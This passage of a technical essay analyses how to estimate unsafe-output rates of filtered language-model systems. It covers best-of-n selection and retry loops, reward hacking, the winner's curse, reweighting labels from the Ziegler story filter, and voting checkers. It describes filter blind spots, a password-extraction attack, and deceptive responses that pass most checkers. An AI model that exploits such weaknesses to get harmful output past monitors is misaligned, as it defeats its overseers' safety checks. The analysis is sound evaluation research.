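This number is also a Bayes factor, the probability of the data under a flat prior on the failure rate divided by their probability if the rate is exactly r. It therefore has a Bayesian interpretation as well as a frequentist guarantee.

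With 3 unsafe completions in 12, the score for a failure rate of one half is only 1.4, too low to rule that rate out. The 95% interval runs from 2.8% to 66% under both plan A and plan B. With 1 unsafe completion in 12, the score for one half would be 26, high enough to rule it out.

The next table compares the two confidence sequences with the textbook interval for a fixed sample when 10% of the labelled completions are unsafe.

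| Labels | Fixed-sample interval | Simple confidence sequence | Score-based confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.1% to 15.9% | 0% to 35.9% | 2.9% to 22.8% |
| 1,000 | 8.1% to 11.9% | 0.5% to 19.5% | 6.9% to 13.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.4% to 10.6% | 6.6% to 13.4% | 8.9% to 11.2% |

At 1,000 labels, the score-based interval is almost twice as wide as the fixed-sample one, and it would need nearly four times as many labels to be as narrow. An evaluator who knows in advance how many labels to collect, and will not look at the results before then, has no reason to use the score-based interval. It saves labels when the answer becomes clear early.

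A confidence sequence corrects only for the evaluator's stopping rule. If the evaluator labels 10,000 attempts drawn at random from the retry log in which 29.5% of attempts are unsafe, the interval is about 28% to 31%. This interval is valid for the logged attempts but not for the raw unsafe rate.

### Early stopping in language model evaluations

Several groups applied these methods to language models in 2026. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) studies programs that improve themselves by producing edited copies and keeping at most one per round. To avoid testing every copy on every task, the method runs the copies and the current program through the tasks in one shared random order. It updates a confidence sequence for each comparison and stops once it has identified a good enough copy or ruled them all out. It also uses scores from earlier rounds to predict the new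 ones. Inaccurate predictions lead to more tests but don't invalidate the result. In six recorded runs in which a Qwen model rewrote its own instructions, the method needed 19.4% of the scores on average and made no wrong decisions.

*CELEUS* estimates a model's average error on a fixed pool of test items. It tests the items predicted to be most informative, fills in the rest with predictions, and corrects for the unequal chances of selection. It reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer tested items than the comparison methods. But Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found on synthetic data that picking questions uniformly at random sometimes beat more elaborate rules.

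An interval for the pool also needs widening before it applies to the broader population of prompts. *CELEUS* adds a margin that depends only on the size of the pool. With 1,000 items and half of a 5% error allowance assigned to this margin, it is 4.7 percentage points on each side, and testing every item in the pool would not reduce it.

Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, takes a Bayesian approach. His tool, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, stops testing when the 97% Bayesian interval is narrow enough, or when further tests barely narrow it. Items must be tested in random order, and the items within each group must be similar enough to treat as interchangeable, so an evaluator should keep ordinary and hard prompts in separate groups. Pilditch ran nine evaluations in full, most with 200 items tested ten times each, and calculated where the tool would have stopped. Stopping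 there would have avoided 57% to 97% of the trials and given scores that differed from the full results by 0.6 percentage points on average.

Stopping when the interval reaches a target width is much safer than stopping on a welcome result, but it still depends partly on the result, because an interval for a rate is narrower when the estimate is close to zero. In a simplified version with one shared rate, a flat prior and a target width of 5 percentage points, an evaluator can stop after 81 completions if none are unsafe. If the true rate is 2%, this happens 19% of the time, and the observed rate is then zero.

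Pilditch's tool guards against this by multiplying the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target whenever the estimated rate is below 1%. In the simplified version, the evaluator would then need 416 completions with no unsafe ones. At a true rate of 2%, that happens in about one in 4,500 evaluations. The lowest rate among the nine main tests was about 5%, so none of them triggered the safeguard. Pilditch checked the safeguard in a separate analysis.

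## Choosing the safest of several approved completions

Releasing the first approved completion, or a random approved one from the batch, gives the same failure rate for any batch size, because neither choice depends on what the completions contain. A system can instead release the approved completion with the lowest risk score. This choice depends on the text, so the released completion is no longer a random draw from those the filter would approve. The true failure rate therefore changes, and it can go down or up depending on how well the scores rank completions that have already passed the filter.

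Suppose that half of a prompt's approved completions have a 0.1% risk of being unsafe and half have a 2% risk, and that the score tells the two kinds apart. The first approved completion is equally likely to be of either kind, so it is unsafe 1.05% of the time. With two approved completions to choose from, the system releases one of the riskier kind only if both are of that kind, which happens a quarter of the time. With k to choose from, the chance is (1/2)^k, so

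failure rate = 0.1% + 1.9% × (1/2)^k.

| Approved completions to choose from | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the safest-scoring one | 1.05% | 0.58% | 0.34% | 0.22% | 0.11% |

Most of the reduction in the failure rate comes from the first few completions. The rate can't fall below 0.1% because the score does not separate safe from unsafe completions within the safer half.

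For scores in general, let u be a completion's position when a prompt's approved completions are in order of risk score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Compared with a random pick, the safest of k releases a completion at position u

k × (1 − u)^(k−1)

times as often. With k equal to four, the lowest-scoring completions come out four times as often, those in the middle half as often, and those at position 0.9 only once for every 250 times. The result therefore depends mostly on how often the lowest-scoring completions fail, and the average quality of the scores matters much less.

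### Batches that leave no choice

A system that draws batches of four and stops at the first batch with an approval may have anywhere from one to four approved completions to choose from. If the approval rate is a, the number of approvals in a batch follows a binomial distribution. The system never stops on a batch with none, so the chance of each count from one to four is its binomial probability divided by the chance of at least one approval, 1 − (1 − a)⁴. At an approval rate of one in ten, 29.2% of batches have exactly one approval and 34.4% have at least one, so the system has no choice to make in 84.8% of the batches it stops on.

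| Approvals in the final batch | Failure rate of the safest | Share of final batches, half approved | Share of final batches, a tenth approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05% | 26.7% | 84.8% |
| 2 | 0.58% | 40.0% | 14.1% |
| 3 | 0.34% | 26.7% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 0.22% | 6.7% | 0.03% |
| Overall failure rate | | 0.61% | 0.98% |

The approved completions are equally risky in both columns. Choosing the safest of several cuts the failure rate from 1.05% to 0.61% when the filter approves half of the completions, but only to 0.98% when it approves a tenth.

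A shortcut gives the same figures for a batch of any size b. The system releases a completion of the riskier kind when every completion in the final batch is either rejected or of that kind, and at least one is approved. The chance of this is

((1 − a/2)^b − (1 − a)^b) / (1 − (1 − a)^b).

Batch size therefore matters under this rule:

| Batch size | Half approved | A tenth approved |
|---|---|---|
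| 1 | 1.05% | 1.05% |
| 4 | 0.61% | 0.98% |
| 8 | 0.28% | 0.88% |
| 16 | 0.12% | 0.69% |

In the running example, suppose the score again splits each prompt's approved completions into two halves, with 20 times as many unsafe completions in the higher-scoring half as in the lower-scoring half. The filter approves 88.2% of completions on ordinary prompts and 18.8% on hard ones, so 93% of final batches on ordinary prompts have three or four approvals, while 71% of those on hard prompts have only one.

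| Rule | Ordinary prompts | Hard prompts | All traffic | Average attempts per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First approved, one attempt at a time | 0.023% | 4.26% | 0.45% | 1.55 |
| Safest in the first batch of four with an approval | 0.006% | 3.66% | 0.37% | 4.31 |
| Safest of four approved completions | 0.005% | 0.89% | 0.09% | 6.21 |

With batches of four, the failure rate falls by 73% on ordinary prompts but by only 14% on hard ones, which produce about 95% of the unsafe outputs. The overall rate therefore falls by a sixth, although the system generates nearly three times as many completions. The last row is for a system that keeps drawing until it has four approved completions, however many attempts that takes. It generates 44% more completions than the batch system, with about three quarters of the extra ones on hard prompts, and its failure rate is a quarter of the batch system's.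 If the scores are good, an operator should decide when to stop by counting approvals rather than attempts.

### Labels collected under a different rule

Suppose an evaluator labels a large sample of outputs from a system that releases the first approved completion, and finds that 1.05% are unsafe. If the operator then switches to releasing the safest of four approved completions, the true rate drops to 0.22%, and the original estimate is almost five times too high. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. An operator who audits the safest-of-four system and then switches to the first approved completion, perhaps to make replies faster, would expect a failure rate of 0.22% when the true rate is 1.05%.

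No fixed conversion factor corrects this, because the gap depends on the approval rate. With batches of four, the two rules differ by 0.44 percentage points if half of the completions pass the filter, and by 0.07 points if a tenth do. Labelling every approved completion in each final batch doesn't help either, because on this prompt 1.05% of those completions are unsafe whichever one the system releases.

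Labeling a random sample of the outputs the system released gives the correct failure rate for any selection rule, without the scores. This rate stays valid only until the operator changes the rule, batch size, threshold or scoring model, or until the traffic changes. An evaluator who has labels and scores for a larger sample of completions can also calculate failure rates for rules the system has not used.

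### When low scores are misleading

The safest-scoring completion is a bad choice if the filter has a blind spot that gives some unsafe texts very low scores. Suppose the lowest-scoring tenth of approved completions are unsafe 5% of the time and the rest 0.5%. The first approved completion then fails 0.95% of the time. The safest of four comes from the lowest tenth whenever at least one of the four does, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34.4%. Its failure rate is

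0.5% + 4.5% × 0.344 = 2.05%,

more than twice the rate for the first approved completion. With 16 to choose from it is 4.2%, and it approaches 5% as the number grows.

The story filter from Redwood Research had blind spots of this sort. Scott Alexander's essay *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* quotes a text in which a character's knees explode and he dies, followed by a string of pornographic search terms. The filter's estimated chance of violence was 0.04%. Because contractors searched for such texts, these texts show that the lowest scores can be badly wrong but not how often the generator would write anything similar. The failures that Ziegler and colleagues found in ordinary completions were less strange, and most only implied an injury, for example by mentioning in passing somebody who had died.

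A score can also be informative over most of its range and wrong at the extreme. Suppose the lowest-scoring 1% of approved completions are unsafe 5% of the time, the next 49% are unsafe 0.1% of the time, and the upper half 2% of the time.

| Approved completions to choose from | 1 | 2 | 5 | 16 | 64 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the safest-scoring one | 1.10% | 0.67% | 0.40% | 0.83% | 2.4% | 5.0% |

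In this example, the failure rate is lowest when the safest-scoring completion is chosen from five approved ones. With 23 or more, this method has a higher failure rate than not selecting by score. An evaluator who tested only small batches would see the failure rate fall as batch size increased and might wrongly conclude that larger batches would be safer.

This pattern is called reward hacking or over-optimisation. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls the best number the hacking threshold. It distinguishes four cases: as selection gets stronger, true quality keeps improving, improves and then declines, declines and then improves, or declines from the start. The score with the bad lowest tenth is an example of the last case.

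They also state a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point, whatever its relation to the score. This claim is too strong. In the table's example, suppose the lowest 0.01% of scores belong to blank texts, which are always safe. The failure rate still falls to 0.40% with five completions and rises to 4.5% with 1,000, but with 100,000 it drops nearly to zero, because the system almost always has a blank text to release. The theorem holds if quality only rises, or rises once and then falls, as the score improves.

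### The winner's curse

Besides choosing badly, a system can misjudge the risk of the completion it chose. In an auction, the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and so pays too much, which economists call the winner's curse. Khalaf and colleagues point out that best-of-n has the same problem. When a system picks the completion with the lowest risk score, that score is often low partly because it happens to underestimate the risk.

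Suppose every approved completion for a prompt has a true risk of 1%, and the filter scores each one at 0.5%, 1% or 1.5% with equal probability. The score is right on average for each completion. But if the operator releases the completion with the lowest of four scores, that score is 0.5% in 80% of cases and averages 0.60%. The released completion is still unsafe 1% of the time, since all four were equally risky, so an operator who uses its score as the risk estimate will underestimate the risk by two fifths.

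If the completions do differ, part of the winner's advantage is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where the true values and the errors are independent and normally distributed. Applied to risk, with errors that average zero, it is

expected true risk = average risk + (score − average risk) × V / (V + W),

where V is the variance of the true risks and W the variance of the errors. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent advantage is real. On a prompt with an average risk of 20%, a winner with a score of 10% would have an expected risk of 15%.

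In this model, a lower score always means a lower expected risk, so noise alone makes the chosen completion look safer than it is but doesn't make selection harmful. Gao and colleagues conclude that when true quality falls as selection gets stronger, something other than this kind of noise must be the cause.

A calibrated score avoids the winner's curse. Among completions with a calibrated score of 1%, 1% are unsafe. A score can be right on average for each completion without being calibrated. In the example where every completion had a risk of 1%, those with a score of 0.5% were unsafe 1% of the time, so the score was not calibrated. A calibrated filter would have given every completion a score of 1%.

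Scores stay calibrated after selection because the system chooses using only the scores. If completions are independent, the other scores give no further information about whether a completion is unsafe once its own score is known. Its risk therefore equals its score whether or not it is chosen, so the average score of the chosen completions equals their failure rate. In the section's first example, a filter that gave the two kinds of completion scores of 0.1% and 2% would be calibrated, and the safest of four would have an average score of 0.22%, equal to its failure rate.

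Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove a similar result in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* for reward models trained on comparisons between pairs of responses. If a model's score for each response is the expected true reward given all the comparisons in its training data, the average score of the chosen responses equals their average true reward, no matter how the system uses the scores to choose.

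In practice, calibration holds only for the mix of completions used to check it. If the filter in the running example gave every approved completion a score of 0.12%, it would be calibrated for a system that makes one attempt per prompt. But if the system retries until the filter approves a completion, 0.45% of the outputs are unsafe, because more of them answer hard prompts. For the score to stay correct when the system chooses among completions for the same prompt, it must be calibrated separately for each kind of prompt.

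Calibration is also hardest to check for the completions most likely to be selected. The completion chosen from 1,000 typically comes from the lowest-scoring 0.1%, and a random sample of 10,000 labelled completions contains only about ten from that range. A calibrated score may also be useless for choosing between completions. For example, a filter that gives every completion for a prompt the same correct average risk is calibrated but can't rank them.

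### How far selection moves the output

Researchers usually use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far best-of-n moves a system's outputs from those of the unfiltered generator. To compute it, they divide each released text's probability under best-of-n by its probability under the unfiltered generator, take the natural logarithm of that ratio, and average over the released texts. The divergence is zero when best-of-n leaves every text's probability unchanged.

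Under the first-approved rule, every approved text becomes 1/a times as probable, where a is the approval rate, so the divergence is ln(1/a). In the running example, the divergence is 0.13 for an ordinary prompt and 1.67 for a hard one.

Many papers had used the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n for the divergence of best-of-n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is only an upper limit. Their counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n releases the worse one with probability 1/2ⁿ, as in the section's first example. The better output can at most double in probability, from one half to one, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when every text is so improbable that the n completions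 are almost certainly all different. It can be far too high when completions are likely to repeat, as with a request for the capital of France.

Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of n beats a fresh completion from the generator at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as judged by the score itself. The reasoning is that n + 1 completions are competing and each is equally likely to be the best. They compare this with the first-approved rule, whose corresponding figure is 1 − a/2. Taking n as four, and an approval rate of one in four so that both rules make four attempts on average, gives:

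| | Best of four | First approved, a quarter approved |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempts | 4 | 4 |
| Wins against a fresh completion | 80% | 87.5% |
| Divergence from the generator | 0.64 | 1.39 |

The first-approved rule gets better scores for the same computation because it stops as soon as a completion is approved and samples more only when needed. But it moves the output further from the generator's original distribution. With a looser threshold that gives the same divergence as best-of-four, it would win only about 74% of the time. Which rule is better depends on whether the operator cares more about limiting computation or keeping the generator's other abilities intact. All these figures assume that the score measures safety accurately, so they don't show which rule produces fewer unsafe outputs.

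### The lowest of a thousand, or the first below the threshold

Alexander's essay describes the story filter as if it used best-of-n, with the generator writing a thousand completions and the system taking the one with the lowest violence score. The system that Ziegler and colleagues built and measured instead drew completions until the classifier accepted one, and gave up after 100 attempts. At their final thresholds, which were close to 0.2%, this left between 3 and 13 of 5,000 prompts without an accepted completion, depending on the classifier.

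A system that returns the first approved completion would be very different from one that chooses the best of a thousand. The classifiers rejected about 30% of random completions. For a prompt with that rejection rate, the first-approved rule has a divergence of 0.36, which is between the formula's values for best-of-two and best-of-three. The formula gives 5.9 for the best of a thousand.

Ziegler and colleagues set the thresholds so that filtering would barely affect the quality of the stories. Human raters preferred the filtered completion to an unfiltered one 49% to 50% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Choosing the lowest-scoring of a thousand completions would probably have hurt quality much more. Alexander shows a set of sample completions for a scene with a nuclear bomb, and the only one that passes the filter is the start of an author's note about writing fan fiction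 for the first time. Notes like this contain no violence, so the best-of-a-thousand rule would often select them over a continuation of the story.

The published failure rate of roughly 3 in 100,000 also applies to the first-approved rule. Under Alexander's version, the rate could be lower if the lowest scores were reliable, or higher if enough texts like the one with the exploding knees received those scores. The published labels can't show which, because they include only two or three unsafe completions that each classifier missed.

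### Over-optimisation in experiments

Most experiments on best-of-n measure the quality or correctness of answers, not their safety, but the mechanism is the same. Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements in 2022. Human labels were too expensive for the number of comparisons they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences, then used a small model to choose the best of n responses and checked the choice with the gold model.

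The gold score first rose with n and then fell, while the small model's own score kept rising. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score followed

gain = d × (α − βd),

where α and β depend on the small reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this form using results for n up to 1,000, then tested it with n up to 60,000, and it predicted the new results well. The formula implies that the gain is greatest at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. If the gain peaked at n = 20, for instance, it would be gone by about n = 9,700. Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance.

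They attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where length helps. A large n produces more of these unusual responses, and the selection rule tends to pick them.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit on how much best-of-n selection can increase the score's average error. Best-of-n can make any text at most n times as probable, since the text has only n chances to appear. So if the score's mean squared error is ε² on the generator's ordinary completions, it is at most n × ε² on the chosen ones, and their average error is at most √n × ε. A score that is typically off by 0.01 could be off by as much as 0.1 on average for the best of 100. Huang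 and colleagues also prove that the loss grows at about this rate in some cases. A larger n also improves the chance of drawing a good response, so the best n balances that benefit against the potential for larger errors. They warn that an operator may have no way of knowing the best n, particularly for an individual prompt.

More training data for the scoring model allows stronger selection, but the benefit is small. Aouad and colleagues repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and n up to 8,192. The highest gain from best-of-n grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. For the smallest scoring models, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, but growth in direct proportion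 to the data fitted far worse. The pattern held even when random noise reversed a third of the preference labels.

### Selecting less aggressively

An operator can limit over-optimisation by capping n, but this also lowers the chance of finding a good completion. Several newer methods keep n large and weaken the selection. Soft best-of-n, which Khalaf and colleagues recommend, picks one of the n completions at random, favouring those with better scores. A single setting adjusts it between a purely random pick and ordinary best-of-n.

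One experiment used 60,000 responses to a single prompt, with scores made misleading only for the top 5%. With the best setting, soft best-of-n achieved a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. Another experiment tested small trained reward models on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. In some of these runs, the reward model's scores conflicted with true quality throughout, and the best setting was not to select at all. Finding the right setting requires a sample of responses with true rewards, so this method still requires labels.

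Their other method, best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of completions for each prompt and releases the one with the best score. It comes very close to the theoretically best trade-off between the score and the divergence. But even with good scores, it does not reduce failures more than drawing a fixed number of completions equal to its average. In the section's first example, choosing from a random number of approved completions that averages four gives a failure rate of 0.31%, compared with 0.22% for exactly four.

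Huang and colleagues go further and limit how much more probable any text can become. Their method calculates a score cut-off from one set of n completions. It then accepts each completion in a second set with a probability that depends on how far its score exceeds the cut-off. If it accepts none, it releases one more random draw. A completion with a very high score therefore has only a limited advantage, which does not grow with n. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy with ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while this method avoided the decline.

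*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead changes the score. The method trains a second model to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. When the prediction is poor, the response is probably unusual, so the method lowers its reward before choosing. On the same mathematics problems, accuracy kept improving as n grew. A safety filter could similarly raise the risk score of texts unlike its training data. That might catch a death scene followed by search terms, but probably not a plainly worded sentence that only implies an injury.

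## Estimating the released failure rate from labelled samples

An evaluator can estimate the released failure rate by labelling one unfiltered completion per prompt instead of the released outputs, provided that each approved completion is then weighted correctly. The evaluator can reuse these labels for several filters, thresholds and retry caps, which saves money because human labels usually cost far more than extra completions.

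### Weighting by the approval rate

For one prompt, let a again be the approval rate and b the chance that a single attempt produces an unsafe completion that the filter approves. A system that retries until approval fails on that prompt with probability b / a, so its released failure rate is the average of b / a over all prompts. The evaluator does not know b, but one labelled completion gives an unbiased estimate of it, which is 1 if the completion is both unsafe and approved and 0 otherwise. Dividing this by a gives an unbiased estimate of b / a. Averaging over prompts then gives

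estimated released failure rate = sum of 1/a over the unsafe approved completions / number of prompts.

The weight 1/a is the average number of attempts the system makes at the prompt. A prompt's completion passes the filter with probability a and then counts 1/a times, so the weights of all approved completions, safe and unsafe, add up on average to the number of prompts. The evaluator can therefore divide by the total weight instead of the number of prompts, which makes the estimate a weighted version of the pooled unsafe share.

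Finding a takes no human labels. The evaluator generates more completions for each prompt and counts how many the filter approves.

For the running example's 100,000 prompts, with one labelled completion each, the calculation is:

| | Ordinary prompts | Hard prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved completions | 79,398 | 1,880 | 81,278 |
| Weight of each | 1.134 | 5.319 | |
| Total weight of approved completions | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
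| Unsafe and approved | 18 | 80 | 98 |
| Total weight of those | 20.4 | 425.5 | 445.9 |

The weighted estimate is 445.9 / 100,000, or 0.446%, which matches the true released rate. Without the weights, the same labels give 98 / 81,278, or 0.12%.

A retry cap changes the weights but not the labels. With a cap of R attempts, the average number of attempts at a prompt is

(1 − (1 − a)^R) / a,

and this replaces 1/a. For a cap of three, the weights are 1.132 for ordinary prompts and 2.471 for hard ones. The unsafe approved completions then have a total weight of 218 and all approved completions one of 94,499, so the estimate is 0.23%, as in the earlier table of retry caps. With a cap of one, every weight is 1 and the estimate is the pooled share.

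### The story filter

Ziegler and colleagues used this method on their 100,033 labelled story continuations. They generated 100 more continuations for each prompt whose labelled continuation was safe, nearly ten million in all, and ran four versions of their filter on them to estimate the approval rates. Each version after the baseline added another kind of training example designed to fool the filter. The unweighted rates below are calculated from the published error counts.

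| Filter's training data | Unsafe continuations approved | Unweighted rate per 100,000 | Reweighted rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Plus examples people wrote | 3 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Plus machine paraphrases | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Plus rewrites made with a software tool | 2 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

The formula printed in the paper's appendix sums over the whole test set, including completions the filter rejected, so taken literally it does not give the released failure rate. In the running example it gives 28.7%, the unsafe share of all attempts in the log of a system with no retry cap. Excluding rejected completions from only the numerator gives 0.29%, which is too low by a factor of 1.55, the average number of attempts per prompt. The numerator and denominator must both cover only approved completions. The published rates cannot come from the literal formula, because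 2.4% of the test set was unsafe even before weighting, about 800 times the rate reported for the baseline filter.

If both sums were restricted in this way, we can also use the published rates to estimate roughly how often the filter approved continuations on the prompts that produced failures. The total weight is then about 100,000, so the baseline's two failures had a combined weight of about 3, or 1.5 each. This means the filter approved about two thirds of continuations on those prompts. The last filter's two failures had weights of about 1.1, so it approved about nine in ten continuations on the prompts that produced them.

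Together, the four filters missed only four different continuations, too few to show whether the correction mattered. The baseline and the paraphrase filter missed the same two, and their estimates, 3.0 and 3.4 per 100,000, differ only because the filters had different approval rates. If one of the baseline's two failures had come from a prompt with an approval rate of 20%, its weight would have been 5 and the baseline estimate would have been about 6.5 per 100,000.

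The correction could have been large, because approval rates varied a great deal between prompts, as they do in the running example. The error counts imply that the filters rejected 26% to 30% of the random test continuations, but Ziegler and colleagues report that the filters rejected 50% to 60% of those proposed during resampling. The two figures would match if every prompt had the same approval rate.

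### Remaining errors in the weights

Ziegler and colleagues describe their estimator as slightly biased, partly because they had to estimate the approval rates. Even if the estimate of an approval rate a is right on average, the weight 1/a is too high on average, because underestimating a raises the weight more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. When the rate is estimated from 100 extra completions, the weight averages about 1% too high for a prompt with an approval rate of 50%. For a prompt with an approval rate of 2%, the filter approves none of the 100 about 13% of the time, which leaves the weight undefined. When it approves at least one, the weight averages 58 instead of 50.

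The story system gave up after 100 attempts, so no prompt should have a weight above 100. With this cap, the correct weight at an approval rate of 0.1% is 95, not 1,000. Ziegler and colleagues found weights between 1 and 100 in their sample, and note that measuring an extreme weight accurately might take more than 100 completions.

A small change removes both problems. Suppose the evaluator generates K extra completions for a prompt and the filter approves X of them. If the labelled completion, which the filter also approved, counts too, the weight becomes

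(K + 1) / (X + 1).

This is always defined, and its average is exactly (1 − (1 − a)^(K+1)) / a, the correct weight for a system with a cap of K + 1 attempts. With 99 extra completions per prompt, the weighted count of failures is therefore an unbiased estimate of the number of unsafe answers from a system that stops after 100 attempts.

Weighting cannot correct for failures that are missing from the sample. In the earlier example, one prompt in a thousand is of a third kind, which has an approval rate of about 1.1% and raises the true released rate from 0.45% to 0.54%. A sample of 100,000 prompts contains about 100 of this kind, and on average one of them has an unsafe labelled completion that the filter approved. That completion has a weight of 92, which is enough to add the missing 0.09 percentage points. But 37% of the time the sample contains no such completion, and the estimate then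 leaves out the failures from these prompts.

With 10,000 prompts, the sample contains no high-weight failures 90% of the time. Otherwise it usually contains exactly one, which adds 0.92 points to the estimate and roughly triples it. The estimator is unbiased, but its result is usually too low and occasionally far too high. Ziegler and colleagues thought their own sample had likely missed a few high-weight failures, which would make the true rate substantially higher than the one they reported.

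### Several checkers and a vote

Some systems replace the single filter with a vote. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, September 2026) studies a loop in which several language models check each completion and the generator tries again until enough of them approve. Watts and Sokol predicted the failure rate from a small labelled sample, then tested the prediction by labelling 1,000 released outputs.

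Watts and Sokol ran two experiments, each with a single prompt. In one, a customer service bot had been told to keep a password secret, and an attack got it to reveal the password in 11 of 50 trials. In the other, a model solved a mathematics problem, a scripted user insisted on a wrong answer, and the model gave a wrong final answer in 62 of 100 trials. They ran 50 checks on every response to find out how often a checker approved it.

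They made each prediction in two ways. The simpler estimator uses one average approval rate for all bad responses and another for all good ones. The more detailed estimator calculates each response's chance of passing the vote from its own approval rate, and then divides the total for bad responses by the total for all responses. With six checkers, the results were:

| | Password | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
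| Predicted from average approval rates | 2.2% | 15.5% |
| Predicted from each response's own rate | 4.2% | 17.2% |
| Observed among 1,000 released outputs | 3.2% | 15.6% |

According to the 2026 text, a response needed four approvals out of six, but the average rates reproduce the predictions of 2.2% and 15.5% only if three were enough. This matches the rule in the original version of the paper (Watts and Sokol, 2024), where four disapprovals trigger a new attempt, so a response with three approvals can pass. With the same inputs, requiring four approvals would give predictions of 0.35% and 3.7%, so changing the requirement by one vote changes the predicted rate by a factor of four to six.

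The predictions for the password task look more accurate than they were because two errors partly cancelled. They overestimated how often the generator would reveal the password and underestimated how often the checkers would miss it. The generator wrote 1,137 responses before 1,000 had passed, and 168 of the 1,137 (15%) revealed the password, compared with 22% in the small sample behind the predictions. The checkers passed 32 of the 168, a miss rate of 19%, while the simpler estimator implied 8% and the more detailed one about 16%. With the correct share of bad responses, the simpler estimator would have predicted a failure rate of 1.4%, less than half the rate Watts and Sokol observed.

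### Why an average approval rate understates the risk

The simpler estimator treats all bad responses as equally easy to catch. On the password task, a checker approved bad responses 18.4% of the time on average. If that rate applied to every bad response, each would have an 8.0% chance of passing the vote with three or more approvals out of six. But the same average could come from a mixture in which 80% of bad responses are obvious and 20% are deceptive, with a checker approving the obvious ones 5% of the time and the deceptive ones 72% of the time. The vote would then stop almost all of the obvious ones but pass 94% of the deceptive ones. Overall, 19% of bad responses would get through, raising the predicted failure rate from 2.2% to 5.1%.

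The gap between the two estimates widens as the vote gets stricter. If all six checkers must approve, the equal-rates assumption gives about 1.5 failures per 100,000 released outputs, while the mixture gives about 1,000. Requiring more approvals quickly eliminates the obvious failures but has much less effect on the deceptive ones, which soon make up nearly all the remaining failures.

The more detailed estimator accounts for this variation but has a small bias in the other direction. With only 50 checks per response, chance makes some bad responses look more deceptive than they are. If every bad response on the password task really had an approval rate of 18.4%, this estimator would predict 2.5% on average instead of 2.2%. More importantly, it can only include kinds of failure that appear in the sample, and the password sample had only 11 bad responses.

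That matters for the very low failure rates that Watts and Sokol extrapolate. For the password task, the simpler estimator predicts that a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost 41 times as much as an unchecked response, and the more detailed one predicts about 160 times as much. Both figures rely on the condition in their proof that the response that checkers approve most often is safe. If it is, the failure rate falls exponentially as spending on checks rises. Watts and Sokol concede that nobody can fully guarantee this when the number of possible responses is enormous. A sample of 50 responses is too small to provide useful evidence about a failure that occurs once in a million responses and fools every checker.

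### When more checking makes the released answers worse

Iyengar gives a counterexample, published in October 2026, in which extra checks increase the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are correct. The system checks each answer several times and accepts it if it passes a majority of the checks. Of the correct answers, 90% pass every check and the rest fail every check. Of the wrong answers, 60% have a 75% chance of passing each check, and the rest have a 5% chance.

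| Checks per answer | 1 | 3 | 9 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 47% | 51% | 57% | 60% |
| Accepted answers that are correct | 56.1% | 54.1% | 51.3% | 50.0% |

Majority voting turns a 75% chance of acceptance into near certainty. The correct answers gain nothing, because repeated checks never change the verdict on them. In general, k checks lower the accuracy of accepted answers compared with one check if

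wrong answers accepted with k checks / wrong answers accepted with one > correct answers accepted with k checks / correct answers accepted with one.

The accuracy of accepted answers can rise even when the system accepts more wrong ones. If the checker instead accepted each correct answer on 60% of checks, unlimited checks would raise the chance of accepting it to 100%, and the accuracy of accepted answers would rise from 46.0% to 52.6%.

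Measurements with real checkers show both patterns. Using published verdicts from eight language-model judges, Iyengar compared one check by a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine checks. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, nine checks raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. Accuracy among accepted answers fell on 61% of the problems, though the average over all problems barely changed. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so more votes could do little to filter them out. On GPQA, a set of science questions, nine checks cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and improved accuracy on 86% of the questions.

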